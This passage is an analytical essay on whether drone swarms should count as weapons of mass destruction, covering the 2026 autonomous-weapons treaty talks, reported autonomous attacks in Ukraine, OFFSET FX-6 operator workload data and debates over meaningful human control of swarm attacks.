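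The second premise adds less to the argument than it seems to. An anti-personnel landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, and enough mines can kill any number of people. Many governments agreed a treaty on landmines without classifying them as WMD. Kallenborn could reply that, unlike an AFADS, mines stay where soldiers put them. That reply would make the weapon's mobility as important to the argument as its failure to recognise civilians.

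Kallenborn offers a better reason to treat a swarm differently from a collection of separate weapons in *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020), a follow-up article for the national security website War on the Rocks. In his example, one drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports and signals to the others that the vehicles are acceptable targets. One gun crew's mistake would not usually spread to other crews, but communication could spread a single drone's error through the whole swarm. Designers might reduce this danger by requiring several drones to confirm a target independently, though drones with the same software could all make the same mistake.

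The machines' error rate also depends on where they fight. Kallenborn acknowledges that a warship on the open ocean is easier to identify than a fighter in a town. A reader of his Modern War Institute article argued that large swarms would mainly attack radars, missiles and airfields, and proposed banning only anti-personnel swarms. In what appears to be Kallenborn's reply, he agreed that anti-personnel swarms worried him most, but said that vehicles were also hard to identify and that air defences might be located among civilians.

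His argument makes a good case for strict limits on large swarms that hunt people. It is less convincing as a reason to classify all AFADS as weapons of mass destruction, because a software update or a change of target could move the same machines in or out of that category.

### Competing definitions and objections to the label

A UN commission on conventional arms adopted the best-known international definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1948, although Kallenborn dates it to 1946. It covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". A sufficiently destructive swarm could qualify, even though it cannot recognise civilians, because the definition concerns only destruction. Kallenborn considers this wording too loose, since an assassin can use a chemical or biological agent to kill one person, and almost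 any gun has a comparable effect.

American law has both a broader and a narrower definition. The federal criminal statute on WMD, section 2332a of title 18, includes bombs, grenades and mines, so a terrorist with one grenade-carrying drone could face a WMD charge. Section 2302 of title 50, which Congress wrote for programmes to defend against WMD, covers only weapons that work through toxic chemicals, disease or radiation. It therefore excludes drones carrying ordinary explosives, however many there are.

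Some scholars, including Christian Enemark and Neil Narang, had questioned the term "weapon of mass destruction" long before Kallenborn proposed widening it. In his summary, critics object that the term groups together weapons that work differently, do vastly different amounts of damage and require different policies. Politicians can also exploit the fear it creates, and the usual example is the case for invading Iraq in 2003. These objections apply to the term in general, but adding conventionally armed drones would make the category even more mixed.

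In War on the Rocks, Kallenborn replied that alternatives such as "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) group weapons that differ just as much from one another and offer no principle for deciding whether a new one belongs. He also cited a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, rising to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. To Kallenborn, this suggests that the public objects to chemical weapons themselves and has not just confused them with nuclear ones. He added that the United States, Russia and China joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but stayed out of the landmine treaty.

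His point about new weapons is sound, because a list of existing types is not enough to classify a swarm. The poll is weaker evidence because its respondents had heard politicians group chemical and nuclear weapons together for years, so their view of chemical weapons cannot be separated from the influence of the label. The treaty record may explain why someone would want swarms classed as WMD, but it does not show that they belong in that category. A new label also might not persuade the major powers to give up weapons they are investing in heavily.

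Supporters of the label would still need to agree on how many drones a swarm must have to qualify. Kallenborn uses 1,000 drones, each with about as much explosive as a hand grenade, as a rough threshold, but he calls for modelling to find a less arbitrary one. An armed OFFSET swarm of 250 robots with similar charges would fall well below that threshold. He also admits that a treaty limit of 1,000 might lead a country to build a swarm of 999.

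### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

The deaths so far attributed to autonomous drones in Ukraine involved far fewer machines. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants, who were probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area.

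In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that forensic analysis found no link to an operator during the flight. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. The operators had chosen a category of target but not the victims, and he argues that this makes it hard to prosecute anyone under laws that require intent.

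Both attacks used far fewer drones than Kallenborn's 1,000. The Campaign's proposed ban on targeting people would cover the Bakhmut weapon if its software selected soldiers as targets. It would not automatically cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was aimed at fuel tanks. The treaty's effect on that drone would depend on whether the operators had enough control over where it flew and what it might hit. The ban would therefore leave some of the danger to civilians to be dealt with by regulation, which is harder.

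Such attacks still seem to be uncommon. Activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Ukrainian forces have used small groups of drones that coordinate their attacks, but *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, found no use of swarms on a meaningful scale. It describes most current technology as one operator running several machines.

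### The treaty talks in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

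The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account from the advocacy group Lex International, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms had disappeared from the text by half past three on the final morning. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts.

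Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Tegmark said that countries had again settled for talk while the weapons enabled atrocities.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots had already called for a forum in which no country could veto progress, and pointed to earlier disarmament treaties that began with the UN General Assembly's support. Such a treaty could pass without Russia or the United States. It would bind them only if they joined, but it could still put pressure on them. Kallenborn noted in 2020 that the United States largely followed the principle of the landmine treaty despite never joining it.

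## Whether one person can control a swarm

FX-6, OFFSET's final exercise, showed that one person could send well over 100 robots around a town, but nobody in the exercise had to decide whether to kill anyone. The Pentagon and its critics disagree about that decision, so the exercise is only partly relevant to their dispute.

### How a command reached the robots

As swarms grow, people have to control the group instead of each machine. The think tank where Scharre works had expected this (CNAS, 2015), and both OFFSET contractors built their systems on that principle.

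Northrop's operator drew on a three-dimensional map with a mouse. A circle called up a tactic named "overhead scan", and a boundary showed where to carry it out. The software divided the area into smaller regions and broadcast each one to the swarm as a job. Every available robot replied with a bid based on its distance from the job, battery level and condition. A central program compared the bids and assigned the work, and the chosen robots then steered themselves. The operator could chain tactics so that one began when another succeeded, or cancel a tactic by scribbling over its icon. In one FX-6 mission described by Taranta and colleagues, the operator deployed every available robot with nine tactics and 14 marks on the map.

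Raytheon's commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked with a model of the town. The commander could choose particular robots for a task or leave the choice to the dispatcher. The team did much of the thinking beforehand by writing a plan in phases, which the commander started by pressing virtual buttons. One commander told Adams and colleagues that running such a plan took little effort but caused a lot of anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. The same commander said there was no real way to amend the plan when new intelligence or threats appeared, so the commander had to issue separate tactics instead.

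### The arithmetic of one operator

Roboticists use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many similar robots one person can run:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If each robot needs 5 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 55 seconds, one person can control 12 robots, the top of the range of 8 to 12 that Taranta and colleagues cite from earlier research.

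Northrop's operator ran 174 robots. At 5 seconds each, attending to all of them once would take 870 seconds, so each robot would have to work alone for about 14 minutes between turns. Raytheon's drones, some of them the same model as Northrop's, could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. An operator handling robots one at a time would barely finish the first round before many of the drones had to land.

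Tactics avoid this problem by letting an operator direct many robots with one command. If an operator spends 30 seconds on a tactic that occupies ten robots, that is 3 seconds per robot. Tactics save less time when robots must act together, because the operator may have to keep adjusting one robot to suit another. On 18 November a Raytheon commander ordered five drones to launch against a target that needed several robots at once, and only one took off.

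Decisions to attack are harder to combine. If a person must judge each target separately and needs an assumed 30 seconds for each, 100 decisions take 50 minutes. General Murray was therefore right to doubt that one person could make 100 such decisions during a sudden mass attack.

A raid on a town need not move that fast, however. Raytheon's shifts at FX-6 lasted between one and three and a half hours, and the 50 minutes one person would need to decide on 100 attacks is less than a quarter of the longest shift. Five people sharing the decisions could make them in ten minutes. Human approval of attacks is therefore still possible, even though one person could not approve 100 at the same moment. Waiting for approval would still be risky, since a robot hovering near an armed enemy may not survive the delay.

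### What the operators managed at FX-6

The largest swarm that either team reported under one operator was Northrop's, with 84 robots in the air and 90 on the ground, 174 in all. The operator worked with a swarm commander, who set the objectives, followed the intelligence and decided what to do next, and turned the commander's decisions into tactics. A health engineer watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots. A field operations officer and eight or nine support staff handled the launch area, repairs and safety. Taranta and colleagues write that they divided the work this way partly because each role was about as much as one person could handle.

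The ratio of 174 to one therefore describes who entered the commands, but it does not mean that one person understood the battle, chose the plan and carried it out. The Northrop team published no workload measurements from the exercise and said a full user study in simulation should come later. When hardware failed or the automation fell short, the operator could not give the swarm new tasks, and robots sat idle.

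On Raytheon's team, Adams and colleagues fitted the two commanders with a chest strap and a microphone, and estimated their workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted any score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%) reached that threshold. The paper reports that the commanders completed their missions.

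The average hides large differences between shifts, and the number of robots does not explain them:

| Shift in November 2021 | Machines available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 14 November | about 90 real, plus simulated ones | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16 November | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
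| 17 November, midday | up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 real and 50 simulated, with two commanders | 0 of 1,046 (one commander measured) |

The highest rate of overload occurred on a rainy day in a hotel conference room, with 26 simulated robots and no real ones. On 16 November, the team was performing for distinguished visitors and wanted as many robots moving as possible. Overload appeared in 16% of the estimates during the first 35 minutes and in under 5% afterwards. The study's longest continuous period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, occurred on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through to 30 simulated robots.

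The commanders' accounts support this. Both said that choosing individual robots by hand increased their workload, and one called it tedious and "error prone". One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic assignment could not be trusted. In one of the two situations that the commander remembered as overload, the software was assigning both real and simulated drones. The commander had to select only the simulated ones, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered staff nearby. Wrong selections rarely carried that risk. Judging targets one by one would involve the same kind of careful selection, with more at stake.

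The 3% figure is rough for several reasons. Both commanders had helped build the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Their headsets could not hold an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of someone supervising a single large drone. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and they filled the gaps with values drawn at random from a distribution based on its good readings. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, so the errors do not all bias the figure in the same direction.

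The study's title is a question about 100 robots, but no single commander directed 100 real ones in any shift with workload data. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different machines, but some were simulated. On 18 November, two commanders directed the 140 real robots and split their half of the town between them. Northrop's result makes it plausible that one person can direct more than 100 real machines, but Raytheon's measurements do not show how hard that is.

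The swarm in FX-6 kept changing size as machines dropped out and returned. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) later tested how such changes affect people. In the experiment, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. After a small reduction in numbers, effort tended to stay higher than when the number had not changed. After a small increase it tended to be lower, as if people had eased into the task. Jumps of eight or more drones removed most of these differences in effort, but accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew.

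The participants were online volunteers watching a screen, with no missions to run, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring. Still, the results suggest that a limit based only on the number of robots would address only part of the problem, because a commander who can handle 100 steady machines may lose track when 30 return from the launch area at once.

### Printed tags and decisions about force

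When a robot's camera read a printed tag, the software looked up the tag's number in a table to identify the object and trigger any required response. Many FX-6 tags had two layers. From a distance, a robot could read only a general label such as "person". It had to come closer to read the inner code, which showed whether that person was hostile, friendly or harmless. In Northrop's swarm, software on the robots handled most of this by itself.

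A robot could miss a tag, but a tag it read correctly left no doubt about who was an enemy. The tags did not allow for a fighter dropping a weapon or a civilian picking one up. Raytheon's commander saw a hostile as an icon inside a ring showing its reach. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects would make more mistakes or have to show the commander its confidence level, and that either could add to the commander's workload.

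The commander might want to see the target before deciding. In earlier exercises, Raytheon's team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, its robots had no link and could not send live video. A rule that a person must judge each attack would therefore require better cameras and radios as well as more time.

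FX-6 measured how hard the commanders were working, which is weak evidence of whether they would use force well. A commander who approved every target without looking would probably have a workload score as low as one who judged each target correctly. To test judgment, researchers would need ambiguous targets, a record of wrongful attacks and missed threats, and commanders who had not designed the system.

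### Does command of the mission count as control of each attack?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross held a workshop on human control in June 2019. In the resulting report, SIPRI (2020) asked what type and degree of control people need in practice over "specific attacks". UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, called human involvement in swarms a "nascent area of research". In *Swarm Robotics*, a longer report for the same institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) urged governments to study how militaries would actually command swarms.

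On one view, a commander controls a swarm by choosing the type of target, the area and the duration, and by keeping a way to stop it. The Ukrainian operators near Bakhmut seem to have worked in much this way, though with far fewer drones than OFFSET's swarms had. On the other view, control requires a person to judge each attack.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, offer a way to compare the two. They distinguish control that people exercise in advance from control at the moment of action. Deciding in advance leaves time to think, but the commander knows less about the situation. Deciding at the last moment brings better information and may leave too little time to use it. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late corrections.

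They argue that a machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, but may not make one itself. A guided torpedo that hits the ship a crew selected only carries out a decision, while an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making one. A swarm with orders to attack armed men within four city blocks resembles that vessel, because its software has to decide who counts as an armed man and whether an attack is still justified when it finds him.

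They also give an example of how much can depend on late information. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and families may be inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, enter the building, or withdraw. A commander who had already authorised attacks on every gunman in the district would have made that choice before anyone knew about the building. A stop command would help only if the commander learned of the families in time and the order reached the robots.

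FX-6 gives reason to doubt both conditions. One Raytheon commander recalled shifts when the position data was at least half a minute old and the team kept issuing orders anyway. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Northrop had an emergency radio channel that could make all its aircraft land and disarm, but Taranta and colleagues describe no equivalent for the ground robots. To stop an armed swarm dependably, a commander would need either a signal that reaches every machine or machines that stop attacking when they lose contact.

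In *The Question of Swarms Control*, published two years before the exercise, Verbruggen (2019) identified four obstacles to human control: lost links, the mental demands on operators, the design of interfaces and controls, and the unpredictability of some kinds of swarm. OFFSET made progress on mental demands and interfaces. It largely avoided unpredictability by assigning tasks centrally. Northrop's engineers preferred this approach partly because it made clear which robots would take which jobs. But the operator could not command the swarm if the central program failed or lost contact. The engineers planned to move the program onto the robots, which would make the swarm harder to disable but could also make it harder for one person to know which robot was doing what.

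In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the demand for control, which they say leads to micromanagement, gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and fails when an enemy jams the radio. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate in a Western army. The commander would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would decide how to achieve the goal. Responsibility would then rest on the unit's training, rules and chain of command, and nobody would need to be able to intervene at every moment.

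Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and they are right in the case of an ambulance.

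An armed swarm that exceeded its limits in the same way might follow a gunman out of its assigned four blocks and into a crowded street. Approval afterwards would not help the people there. The proposal could address this by making some limits absolute, but the machine would then lose some of the initiative it is meant to have. The proposal's case against meaningful human control is also weaker than it looks, because it defines such control as having enough awareness, time and means to intervene, which does not require steering by remote control. It also acknowledges that the mutual trust between commanders and soldiers does not carry over to machines.

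They are right that someone always decides to deploy a weapon, so responsibility never disappears altogether, but it can fall on the wrong person. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of drone swarms in disaster response, that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. An operator nominally in charge of 174 armed robots, with location data half a minute old and no usable video, could be blamed for a killing that no one in that role could have prevented.

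Whether limits set before launch provide enough human control should depend on what can change afterwards. For a swarm attacking radars in an empty desert, limits on target type, area and time, along with a reliable way to stop the attack, could reasonably count as meaningful control, because little that matters is likely to change. In a town, people can surrender, get hurt or walk into the line of fire within seconds. Limits set in advance are not enough for attacks on people there, and a person should judge each attack using current information.

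That would not require a pilot for every robot. The swarm could search, plan routes and move suitable robots into position, much as OFFSET's swarm did, then wait while one of several people decided whether to attack. The force would be slower, would need more staff and could not attack if its communications link was jammed. It would keep much of what OFFSET demonstrated, which was one person directing the movements of a very large group of robots.
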